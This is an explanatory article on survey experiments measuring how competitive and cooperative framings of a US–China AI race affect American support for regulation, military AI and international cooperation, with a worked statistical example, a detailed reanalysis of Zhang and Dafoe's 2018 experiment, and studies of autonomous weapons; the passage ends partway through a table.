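# Survey experiments on competitive and cooperative framings of AI governance

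## What these experiments test and how to read them

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of people different texts to read and then ask everyone the same questions. Researchers have used this method to study a dispute over the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, agencies and agreements that control how people build and use it. Many American politicians and companies argue that the United States is in a race with China and that strict regulation would hand China the lead by slowing American developers down. Their opponents argue that the race makes rules and agreements more urgent, because developers in a hurry skip safety work. Both camps make these arguments to the public, and the experiments measure how the arguments affect public support for each kind of policy.

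### The race argument in American policy

The news site Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces the corporate use of the argument to 2018, when Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned US senators that limiting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 used the argument against the California bill, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. On a website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, they warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their representatives.

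In December 2025, President Donald Trump used the race argument against state AI laws in general. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would protect children and copyrights.

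By September 2026 the dispute had shifted to whether the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just said that it should. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported Trump's reply that the United States leads China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, favored "some guardrails" but called the loss of America's edge a national security threat. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, had said in June that the edge was six to nine months and that overregulation could eliminate it. Some others in power disagreed, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies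 as "lonely" in wanting to accelerate without ground rules.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over fears about the technology, argued the opposite in television interviews on the same day as Trump's remarks, saying he wanted the United States and China to agree on a "mutual slowing". *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies in July, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group critical of both camps, points out that any such effort would need China's cooperation.

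In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) challenges the race argument's claims about national security. Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it needs three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that safety rules slow developers down considerably, and that extra speed improves security more than oversight would. Against the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Survey experiments cannot settle this dispute, because they measure whether a message persuades people, not whether it is true.

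Lobbyists evidently believe that the race argument persuades people. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before Trump's second term, describes advertisements by the American Edge Project that attacked AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Meta, Facebook's parent company, had funded the group as part of a campaign costing more than $85 million. The piece also relates investor Marc Andreessen's account of conversations in Washington, in which policymakers who favored regulation started to talk about beating the Chinese once he brought up China. But Andreessen has money at stake, and his account is about officials, so it doesn't show what ordinary voters think after seeing one of those advertisements.

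### Why a rivalry message could move opinion in either direction

A rivalry message is a text saying that the United States is competing with China in AI and must stay ahead. A cooperation message is a text saying that the race is dangerous for everyone, or that the two countries should work together.

A rivalry message could either lower or raise support for domestic regulation, meaning binding rules on AI that one country sets for its own developers and users. Lower support is the more obvious prediction, because someone who had thought of AI regulation as a matter of scams and children's chatbots now has to weigh it against the risk of Chinese dominance. But the same message also implies that AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates, and a reader who had given AI little thought might conclude that somebody should be watching the companies that build it. The word "race" may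 also remind readers of arms races and their accidents and near misses. In that case, a rivalry message would have some of the same effect as a cooperation message.

A message that portrays China as an adversary could either lower or raise support for international agreements (commitments between countries on AI, from shared safety standards to enforced limits). It could make readers doubt that China would keep its word. But an agreement that binds both countries also avoids the disadvantage that the race argument attributes to rules that bind only Americans. Someone who fully accepts the rivalry message could therefore oppose domestic rules and want a treaty for the same reason, while someone who distrusts any deal with Beijing could still want strict rules at home. A researcher who asked both of them only whether they favor "regulating AI" would miss this difference.

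Surveys of Americans also don't measure how race talk affects debates within China, which might in turn affect agreements. In 2025, the White House published an AI plan that opened with the race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai just afterward, a Chinese participant said this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

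Surveys also need separate questions about military spending and the speed of development. Fear of China might raise support for military AI without changing opinion on consumer protection. Respondents may also want American companies to move fast and the government to inspect what they build. Federal policy has combined similar aims. As the Internet Governance Project recounts, in his executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump praised the refusal to burden AI companies with regulation but also asked them to give federal agencies access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

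A framing's effect on support for a domestic AI regulator is poor evidence of its effect on support for a deal with China. The two policies are advancing separately. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

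### Frames, random assignment and treatment effects

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one consideration over others. "AI regulation will make America lose its lead over China" and "AI regulation will keep an arms race under control" are two frames for the same policy. A framing effect is the change in people's answers caused by seeing one frame rather than another, or no frame at all.

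A pure frame changes only which consideration readers have most in mind, but messages about AI usually do more. A text that puts the American lead at six to nine months emphasizes competition, but it also gives many readers a figure they did not know. If the text attributes the figure to a White House adviser, readers also get a hint about which party holds the view. An experiment with that text measures the combined effect of the emphasis, the figure and any attribution.

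A pollster could try something cheaper and compare people who have already heard the race argument with people who have not. The comparison would mislead. Regular viewers of business news probably hear the argument more than most, and they may well have differed from other people in income, party and opinion of regulation before they ever heard it. Random assignment removes this problem. A computer decides by chance who reads which text, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and statisticians know how to allow for luck. One of the groups is the control group, whose members answer the same questions without reading the message under test. The treatment effect is then a subtraction:

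treatment effect = mean answer under the message − mean answer under control

For a yes-or-no question the mean is just the percentage who answer yes, and the effect comes out in percentage points.

A treatment effect is an average, so it can be zero even when a message drew some people toward regulation and drove as many others away. This could happen here because two plausible predictions point in opposite directions. Partly for this reason, researchers compare effects among Republicans and Democrats, though such comparisons need much larger samples. The effect also depends on what the control group already had in mind. Prior exposure, meaning that people encountered the message in daily life before the experiment, can shrink the measured effect because the control group has heard the message too.

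### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,500 people to three groups of 500 and ask them all whether they support AI regulation. The figures here are invented.

| Group | Support for regulation | Difference from control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | – | – |
| Rivalry message | 54% | −6 | −12.1 to +0.1 |
| Cooperation message | 63% | +3 | −3.0 to +9.0 |

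Each difference has a standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray from its true value through luck alone. For shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the formula is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between the rivalry message and control is √(0.54 × 0.46/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500), or about 3.1 percentage points. It is also about 3.1 for the other two comparisons. By convention, a difference counts as reliable if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, or equivalently if the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, leaves out zero.

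Support clearly differs between the two message groups, by 63 − 54 = 9 points, which is nearly three standard errors, with an interval from about 3 to 15. Neither group differs significantly from the control group, though the rivalry group comes close and the cooperation group does not. The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the two messages leave people with different opinions, but they cannot tell which message changed opinions. Perhaps the rivalry message lowered support and the cooperation message did nothing, which would fit the results well. The results also fit, less well, with the rivalry message doing nothing, the cooperation message raising support, and support in the control group coming out a little high by chance.

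The nine-point figure is the difference between the two messages, so a journalist would be wrong to write that rivalry talk "cuts support for AI regulation by nine points." The estimated effect of the rivalry message alone is a drop of six points, and that estimate is uncertain. Without the control group, the researchers would have known only the nine-point difference, and both messages might have raised support or both lowered it. It would be just as wrong to report that the rivalry message had no effect, because its interval extends to a fall of 12 points, which would matter a great deal in politics.

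Larger samples make it possible to detect smaller effects. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error drops to about 2.2 points, and a six-point fall would count as reliable. A three-point rise would need a little over 2,000 people per group. Testing more outcomes, however, raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test two messages on four outcomes and none of the effects is real, the chance that at least one of the eight comparisons is statistically significant by luck is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because the same people answer several questions. A study that named its main outcome in advance deserves more trust than one that reports whichever of the eight comparisons was significant.

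### Four designs and what each can measure

The invented study is a randomized message experiment, the design that bears most directly on the dispute. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used this design in 2018 to test messages about an AI arms race with China. Results from such experiments hold for the text that respondents read, and usually for the few minutes after they read it.

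In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. One proposal might include China and provide for outside inspectors, while the other excludes China and relies on companies to report on themselves. Researchers often summarize the results with marginal means, each of which is the average support for all proposals that contain a given feature. If proposals that include China win 56% of the time and those that exclude it win 44%, including China raises a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. But people have to choose one of the two proposals each time, so the results could be the same even if they disliked every proposal. Researchers also vary only the policy, not how it is talked about. They can learn that people prefer agreements that bind China, but not how a speech about beating China would affect that preference.

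Pollsters who test campaign messages often ask a question, present some arguments, and ask the question again. This design can detect small shifts with few people because it compares each person's answers before and after the arguments. But it has no comparison group that answers twice without seeing the arguments. People may change their answers because the second asking makes them think harder, or because they have guessed what the pollster is looking for. If they read arguments from both sides, the pollster also can't tell which side's argument moved them. The solution is to ask everyone twice and randomly choose who reads the message in between, which makes the test a randomized experiment that is more precise than usual.

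A trade-off question includes a downside of a policy in its wording, such as "Should the government regulate AI even if this lets China take the lead?" The answers measure support under that wording only. They can't show how mentioning China affects support, because nobody in the poll answered the question without it. Comparing the result with another pollster's plainer question is unreliable when the two polls differ in date, sample and answer options. The wording also treats a disputed premise as true. Abiri would reject the premise that regulation means losing the lead, but a respondent who agrees with Abiri can only answer yes, no or don't know. A pollster can solve the first problem by including the clause about China for a random half of the sample and omitting it for the rest. The difference in support between the halves is then a treatment effect, but the clause still presents a disputed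 downside as fact.

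## The 2018 American experiment on an AI arms race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested one rivalry message and two cooperation messages on a national sample of American adults. Only the message about the risk of war clearly changed the average answer to any question, making people less favorable to military investment in AI. No message had a detectable effect on support for cooperating with China. The experiment did not measure attitudes toward domestic regulation.

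### The sample, the articles and the two statements

The survey firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people online between June 6 and 14, 2018. It kept 2,000 of them, matched to the adult population by gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. The arms-race experiment was part of a long survey on AI for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance.

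Everyone in the experiment first read a short introduction, which said that according to "leading analysts", an AI arms race was beginning and the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The 510 people in the control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three continuations, written like short news articles.

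The stay-ahead article, which 505 people read, was the rivalry message. It described some military and technology leaders who wanted the government to spend far more on AI research and work with American companies, especially on military systems, to keep the country ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior official on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The official wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning the AI arms race" and compared the Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

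The war-risk article went to 493 people. It said that some prominent thinkers feared the two countries would hurry to deploy military AI they could neither fully understand nor control, which could lead to a catastrophic accident, such as a rapid, automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The article ended with a quotation from Elon Musk, identified as the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who called national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".

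The remaining 492 people read the common-humanity article. Its paragraph about accidents was identical to the one in the war-risk article, and only the quotation differed. In this one, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had recently died, warned that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" but said that with proper management researchers "can create AI for the good of the world".

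All 2,000 people then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2), with "I don't know" as a further option:

- The United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The examples were research money for the military and universities, and joint work with technology companies.
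- The United States should make a serious effort to cooperate with China and so avoid the dangers of an arms race, "even if" this means losing some American advantages. The examples were joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, and common safety standards.

### Effects on the two statements

Zhang and Dafoe show their treatment effects in a chart and print the full distribution of answers for each group. The estimates below are recalculated from those distributions. As in their analysis, anyone who answered "I don't know" is given the average score of the whole sample. The intervals are calculated without the survey weights, which would widen them a little.

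| Group | Military investment: average score | Difference from control (95% interval) | Cooperation: average score | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.61 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Stay ahead | 0.54 | −0.08 (−0.21 to +0.06) | 0.46 | −0.09 (−0.23 to +0.04) |
| War risk | 0.45 | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.03) | 0.61 | +0.05 (−0.09 to +0.19) |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | −0.01 (−0.14 to +0.12) | 0.60 | +0.04 (−0.10 to +0.18) |

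The fall of 0.17 after the war-risk article is the only one of the six differences whose interval excludes zero. Zhang and Dafoe describe it as a decrease in agreement "by 27%", meaning 27% of the control group's average score of 0.61, not 27 percentage points or 0.27 of a scale point.

A percentage drop in the average means little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The percentages of people are easier to interpret. Agreement with military investment fell from 49% in the control group to 46% among readers of the war-risk article. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. So the article mostly reduced strong support and added some opponents, while a large plurality remained in favor. Zhang and Dafoe describe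 the effect better elsewhere in the report, where they say that the article "slightly decreases" support.

Even this one effect is fairly uncertain. Its interval runs from about 5% to about 50% of the control group's average. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons (three articles and two statements), which raises the chance of at least one false positive to roughly 26%. A difference as large as 0.17 would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time in a single comparison, or about 9% after a strict correction for six. Zhang and Dafoe made such corrections elsewhere in the survey but mention none here. The effect is probably real, since it goes in the expected direction, but a single experiment of this size does not establish it.

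The other five results do not prove that the articles had no effect. Zhang and Dafoe write that the stay-ahead and common-humanity messages "failed to affect" policy preferences, but with about 500 people per group, the experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.17, the size of the one it did detect. The stay-ahead article could have lowered support for cooperation by as much as 0.23 points, or raised it slightly.

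Readers of the war-risk article scored 0.15 points higher on cooperation than readers of the stay-ahead article, a gap just over twice its standard error. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. The choice between the two articles therefore seems to affect support for cooperation slightly, but, as in the invented example, it is unclear which article moved opinion.

The stay-ahead article argued for more military investment, but its readers were slightly less in favor of it than the control group. The difference is well within the range of chance. Still, the article's comparison of China's program to the building of the atomic bomb may have frightened some readers instead of rallying them, which would fit the idea that talk of a race can work as a warning.

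### Wanting both investment and cooperation

Across all four groups, about 48% agreed with the investment statement and about 49% agreed with the cooperation statement. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so a person's view of military investment was almost no help in predicting their view of cooperation.

Zhang and Dafoe add that 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored military investment. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation. About half of all respondents favored investment, so if the two answers were unrelated, about half of those who favored cooperation should have favored investment too. A figure of 29% would make the correlation clearly negative. Perhaps 29% is the share of all respondents who agreed with both statements, which would fit much better. Under either reading, a sizable group favored both.

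In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a podcast episode about the survey, Zhang discussed people who want both military strength and cooperation, saying that Americans "don't seem to understand that there's a trade-off between the two". When the host suggested that they might instead hope to keep military strength while cooperating, Zhang said the question needed further investigation.

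The host's suggestion deserves more weight than Zhang and Dafoe give it in their report. During the Cold War, the United States built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union, and many officials thought the weapons helped the negotiations. A respondent who wants both military AI research and common safety standards is asking for something similar. The two policies conflict only if investment makes China less willing to cooperate. It may, but neither the articles nor the statements included that claim.

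This also affects the advice Zhang and Dafoe draw from the experiment, that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". They did not test such an explanation, but they propose that later experiments do so, using longer opinion pieces or videos arguing that military investment makes cooperation less likely. Their closest evidence is that the correlation was somewhat more negative among readers of the war-risk article (−0.12) than in the control group (−0.06), but with groups of this size, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

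### What the control group had already read

Members of the control group read that the United States and China were spending billions in an AI arms race before they rated a statement about not falling behind China. The treatment effects therefore measure what each article added to this arms-race framing.

This matters most for the stay-ahead article. If hearing about a race with China raises support for military AI considerably, but hearing about it again adds little, then the introduction would have raised support in all four groups and the article's measured effect would be close to zero, as it was. The result would be the same if hearing about a race had no effect. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read nothing about a race and rated a statement that didn't mention China. Their result for the stay-ahead article provides little evidence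 about whether a politician can change opinion by being the first to mention China in a debate.

The introduction could have weakened the effect of the war warning too, since a list that includes autonomous weapons and propaganda is already alarming. Some respondents had probably also seen the warning before the experiment. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate several problems that AI might cause. One of these, shown to a random 766 of the 2,000 respondents, was the escalation of an arms race with China. Its description included the war-risk article's sentences about systems that the two countries "do not fully understand or can control" and about accidents with nuclear weapons. This item probably came before the experiment, because Zhang and Dafoe list their main results roughly in the order of the questionnaire and list the item's results first.

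If so, nearly two in five members of the control group had already read most of the war-risk article, which would make the article's effect look smaller than it is. Because the item was randomly assigned, a researcher could repeat the analysis, without collecting new data, on the 1,234 people who did not receive it. The standard errors would rise by about a quarter, so the result might well be inconclusive.

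### Messages tied to particular speakers

Each article combined an argument with a speaker. The rivalry argument came from an unnamed security official, the war warning from the celebrity businessman Elon Musk, and the appeal to humanity from a revered scientist. If the rivalry article had little effect, the argument may be weak, or readers may not care what an anonymous official writes in a leaked memo. The same argument might have had more effect coming from a famous general. An experimenter can separate the effects of argument and speaker by assigning them independently, so that some people read the war warning from the official and others read the rivalry argument from Musk.

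The experiment allows one fairly clean comparison, between the war-risk and common-humanity articles. They differ only in their quotations, so any difference between their readers must come from the quotations or from chance. Average support for military investment was 0.16 points lower after Musk's quotation than after Hawking's, a little over twice the standard error. The paragraph about nuclear accidents, which both groups read, therefore can't explain the war-risk article's effect by itself.

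There are at least two explanations. Musk's phrase "World War Three" may have caused most of the effect, either because it is so vivid or because he said it. Alternatively, the paragraph about accidents may have lowered support, and Hawking's hopeful ending may have raised it again. The second explanation would be useful to people who write cooperation messages, because it suggests that reassurance can cancel the effect of a warning. The experiment can't show which is right, because no group read the paragraph without a quotation. Zhang and Dafoe label the war-risk article "risks of arms race", which is a little misleading because the common-humanity article described the same risks at the same length.

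Musk's public image has also changed considerably since 2018, so the same article might have a different effect today.

### Costs written into the questions

Both outcome statements present a trade-off, with the downside in the "even if" clause. The 49% of the control group who supported military investment therefore supported it even though it may make an arms race worse. A plain question about military AI research would have left out both this downside and the statement's reason for investing (not falling behind China), so support might have been higher or lower.

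The "even if" clauses may also explain why the war-risk article affected responses to one statement and not the other. The clause in the investment statement was about a worse arms race, and people who read the article had just learned how terrible an arms race could be, so they had a reason to take that clause seriously. The clause in the cooperation statement was about losing American advantages, which the article did not discuss. If this guess is right, the article mainly made people give one clause more weight, and it might have had a smaller effect on a plain question about military spending. Researchers could easily test this by leaving out the "even if" clauses for a random half of the sample.

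The cooperation statement is also hard to interpret because it covers two different policies, common safety standards and joint research between American and Chinese laboratories. A person who fears the theft of technology could welcome shared standards but reject joint research. A message that raised support for standards and lowered support for joint research could leave the average response unchanged. The small effects on this statement are therefore weak evidence about support for any particular agreement.

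The experiment's main limitation for the dispute over American AI laws is its choice of outcomes, which do not show how a rivalry message changes support for domestic regulation. Someone who turns against military investment after reading about World War Three might also want strict rules for AI companies, or might have no opinion on them. Other questions in the same survey do not show this effect either. In one, 82% of respondents agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, but the question did not mention China, and respondents could agree without supporting a law. Respondents also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage the arms race. Among those who received the item, 56% called it very important and 19% somewhat important, but respondents gave similar ratings to all 13 problems on the list, from hiring bias to self-driving cars.

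### Effects by party

Zhang and Dafoe did not report treatment effects by party for this experiment, but anyone can compute them from the survey's public data and code. Both are on Harvard Dataverse, according to *Appendix A*, the Center for the Governance of AI's online version of the survey's methods section.

Any estimate of how the effects differ by party would be very imprecise. The sample contains 470 Republicans and 699 Democrats, counting people who lean toward a party, and the other 831 are independents or support neither party. With four groups, about 118 Republicans and 175 Democrats read each text. The standard error of a party difference in effect would be about 0.18 points, so the difference would have to reach about 0.36 points to count as reliable, more than twice the war-risk article's effect on the whole sample. A moderate party difference would most likely go undetected,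 so failing to find one would be almost no evidence that the parties respond alike.

### How Americans rated the two countries' research

In 2018, many Americans did not think the United States was ahead of China in AI, which is the premise of a message about staying ahead. Zhang and Dafoe asked a random half of the sample to rate American AI research and development against that of other industrialized countries, and the other half to rate China's.

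| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Below average | 5% | 4% |
| Don't know | 23% | 27% |

On a scale from 0 (below average) to 3 (best in the world), respondents rated the United States 0.08 points lower than China on average (standard error 0.03), a small but reliable gap. The result shows that there was no general belief in an American lead. But since nobody rated both countries, it doesn't mean that most respondents would have put China first if Zhang and Dafoe had asked them to choose.

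Zhang and Dafoe regard both ratings as too low. By their measures, the United States led the world in AI and China came second. The United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and 34% of the presenters at a major AI conference in 2017, while China had 23% of each. They suspect that news coverage of China catching up influenced the public, and warn that exaggerating China's strength could increase tension between the countries. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Zhang offered a simpler explanation, that Americans underrate their country's science in general. In 2015, the Pew Research Center found that 45% of American scientists but only 15% of the public considered American scientific achievements the best in the world.

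Given these ratings, people probably read the stay-ahead article in different ways. Those who believed America led would have read it as a call to protect that lead, while those who thought China was at least level may have read it as confirmation that America was behind. Zhang and Dafoe proposed that later studies test how opinion changes when people receive accurate information about the two countries' abilities. Their own articles contained no such information beyond the official's remark about China.

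### Where cooperation seemed possible

Supporting an attempt to cooperate is different from expecting it to succeed. Zhang and Dafoe measured the expectation separately by giving each respondent three of five problems and asking how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on each. The average estimates, of which the middle three are recalculated from the published answers, were:

- 48% for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values
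- about 45% for preventing AI cyberattacks
- about 43% for banning lethal autonomous weapons
- about 40% for guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation
- 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties

Zhang and Dafoe take this to mean that Americans saw some potential for cooperation on every problem, but the average estimate was also below 50% on every problem. Respondents could only choose from broad ranges, such as "40–60%", and the middle range was the most popular answer each time, so many may have been unsure. The ranking of the problems is more informative than the exact figures. AI safety came first and surveillance came near the bottom. Zhang and Dafoe find the surveillance result unsurprising, given how far the two governments differ on human rights.

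Nearly half of Americans were thus willing to give up some advantages for the sake of cooperation, though the average respondent thought cooperation slightly less likely than not. These opinions date from June 2018, when few people had much reason to think about an AI race. ChatGPT was released more than four years later. More recent evidence on trust is discouraging for cooperation. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which each public trusted the rival government least of all the actors involved in governing AI.

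## Other randomized tests of rivalry with China

Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about domestic regulation. No large American experiment since then appears to have tested whether reading about the race with China changes support for regulating American AI companies, as the industry's advertisers hope it does. Researchers have randomized messages about foreign competition, but they measured support for autonomous weapons, restrictions on foreign technology, sharing personal data and closer ties with Africa.

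It would be easy to test whether a text about rivalry with China changes people's views on regulating AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested positive and negative messages about AI's environmental impact on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI adoption. So a short text can change what people think about regulating AI, at least just after they read it. It is still unknown whether a text about China would also change their views, and in which direction.

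One registered study has nearly the right design for testing a rivalry framing. In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, Betai and Chen (2025) planned to assign 3,500 to 4,000 online workers to a control group or one of six short lessons about AI, including one on geopolitical competition and global inequality in AI capacity. Their outcomes include support for government regulation of AI and for global cooperation. But they mainly sought participants in low- and middle-income countries, most of whom live in neither the United States nor China. A freelancer in Kenya who reads that AI power is concentrated abroad learns that Kenya is behind, which is a different message from "we must stay ahead of China". The lesson also combines competition with inequality, so an effect could come from either. The registry entry, from December 2025, lists no results.

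### Weapons that other countries are building

The closest substitute for the missing experiment is about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. *AI on the Battlefield?* describes a randomized test in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons raised support for the weapons. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

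This is causal evidence for something Zhang and Dafoe found only as a correlation. The message raised support for building weapons without detectably lowering support for limiting them, which suggests that people don't see the two as opposite ends of one scale. The null result on cooperation should be read cautiously, because even with 800 people in each group, a change of less than about five percentage points could not be distinguished from chance. Still, a politician who uses foreign competition to win support for a weapons program does not necessarily lose the public's support for a treaty.

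The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that people regard as taboo. The result for allies makes this less clear, because an ally's weapons are hardly a threat. People may instead have inferred that the weapons work, or that they are coming anyway and American restraint would achieve nothing. Either inference would raise support without fear of a rival. If so, part of the effect of a message about China comes from learning that someone else is building the technology, and a message about Britain might work nearly as well. Subtracting the effect of an ally's weapons from the effect of a rival's would show how much is due to rivalry.

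The political scientist Michael Horowitz had reached a similar result earlier. Horowitz (2016), *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, described an experiment in which Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when the question presented them as more necessary, for example to protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports a lecture in which Horowitz said that people were also more likely to support the weapons when they heard that other nations were developing them, and that their moral qualms vanished once they heard that adversaries already had the technology.

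"Vanished" is probably too strong. Carpenter's critique of the experiment, *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), reports that when the question included no favorable context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. When Horowitz told people to assume that the weapons were both necessary and effective, 50% were still opposed. If the two questions are comparable, the favorable context did not reduce opposition, and any new supporters came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. Opponents may have reacted differently to news that adversaries were developing the weapons, which these figures do not cover. Still, the figures are a reason to ask whether a rivalry message converts opponents or only helps undecided people make up their minds.

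Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found majority opposition to such weapons, also objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in the weapons' favor. No participants read about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replied that because the public already opposed the weapons, the informative test was whether favorable arguments could change that, and that unfavorable ones would probably have increased the opposition. This is a fair defense of the design, but voters in a real dispute hear arguments from both sides, about China's weapons and about accidents, and the experiment can't show what they would think after hearing both.

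They also disagreed about Horowitz's convenience sample, which was not designed to represent the country. Horowitz pointed out that opposition in the group given no added context was close to what Carpenter had found in a national sample. This similarity is reassuring about the initial level of opinion, but less so about the treatment effects, because two groups with similar initial opinions can react differently to the same argument.

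A later Gallup poll found a larger shift but did not measure a treatment effect. It found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, while support was 53% in a scenario where other nations developed them first. This 14-point gap is the difference between answers to two questions, and some of it may reflect a feeling that a new condition calls for a new answer. The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) replaces the question's "other nations" with China. Americans might well react more strongly to China by name, but the poll did not test this.

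Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which made no significant difference to support for using the weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did affect support, and in similar ways in all four countries. These results don't conflict with Horowitz's, because this experiment was about using a weapon against an enemy, while his lecture was about building one because an enemy has it. But the experiment suggests that a hostile state in the scenario is not enough by itself to make people more permissive.

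Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots*. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from the analysis of satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in every country. The survey did not randomize any message, so its results are correlations. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Europeans who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. For Americans, Jungherr and colleagues instead highlight a link between support and trust in the United States.

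These correlations are compatible with Horowitz's experiment. Hearing that an adversary has a weapon could raise everyone's support by ten points while general opinions of AI still explain most of the differences between people.

Jungherr and colleagues also found, against their own prediction, that people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. If they are right, a warning about AI could have the same effect as a rivalry message. But their explanation is only a guess, because the survey's questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, not foreign armies. The correlation could also come from people who think AI is powerful in every way. In 2018, however, the article that warned of war lowered support for military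 investment.

### Restricting foreign technology and regulating one's own

*International Competition and Technological Preferences* (Zhang and Zu, 2025), a pilot study with 199 Americans, comes closer to civilian regulation. Zhang and Zu described a technology that was becoming popular with consumers and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. They randomly varied how advanced the technology was and who owned it. In one version, it was an AI product of average sophistication (ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the examples), owned by an unnamed foreign country that competes with the respondent's own and does not hold free elections.

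The average answers were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more encouragement:

| Technology | Domestic owner | Owner in a friendly country | Owner in a competing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sophistication | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Most advanced | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

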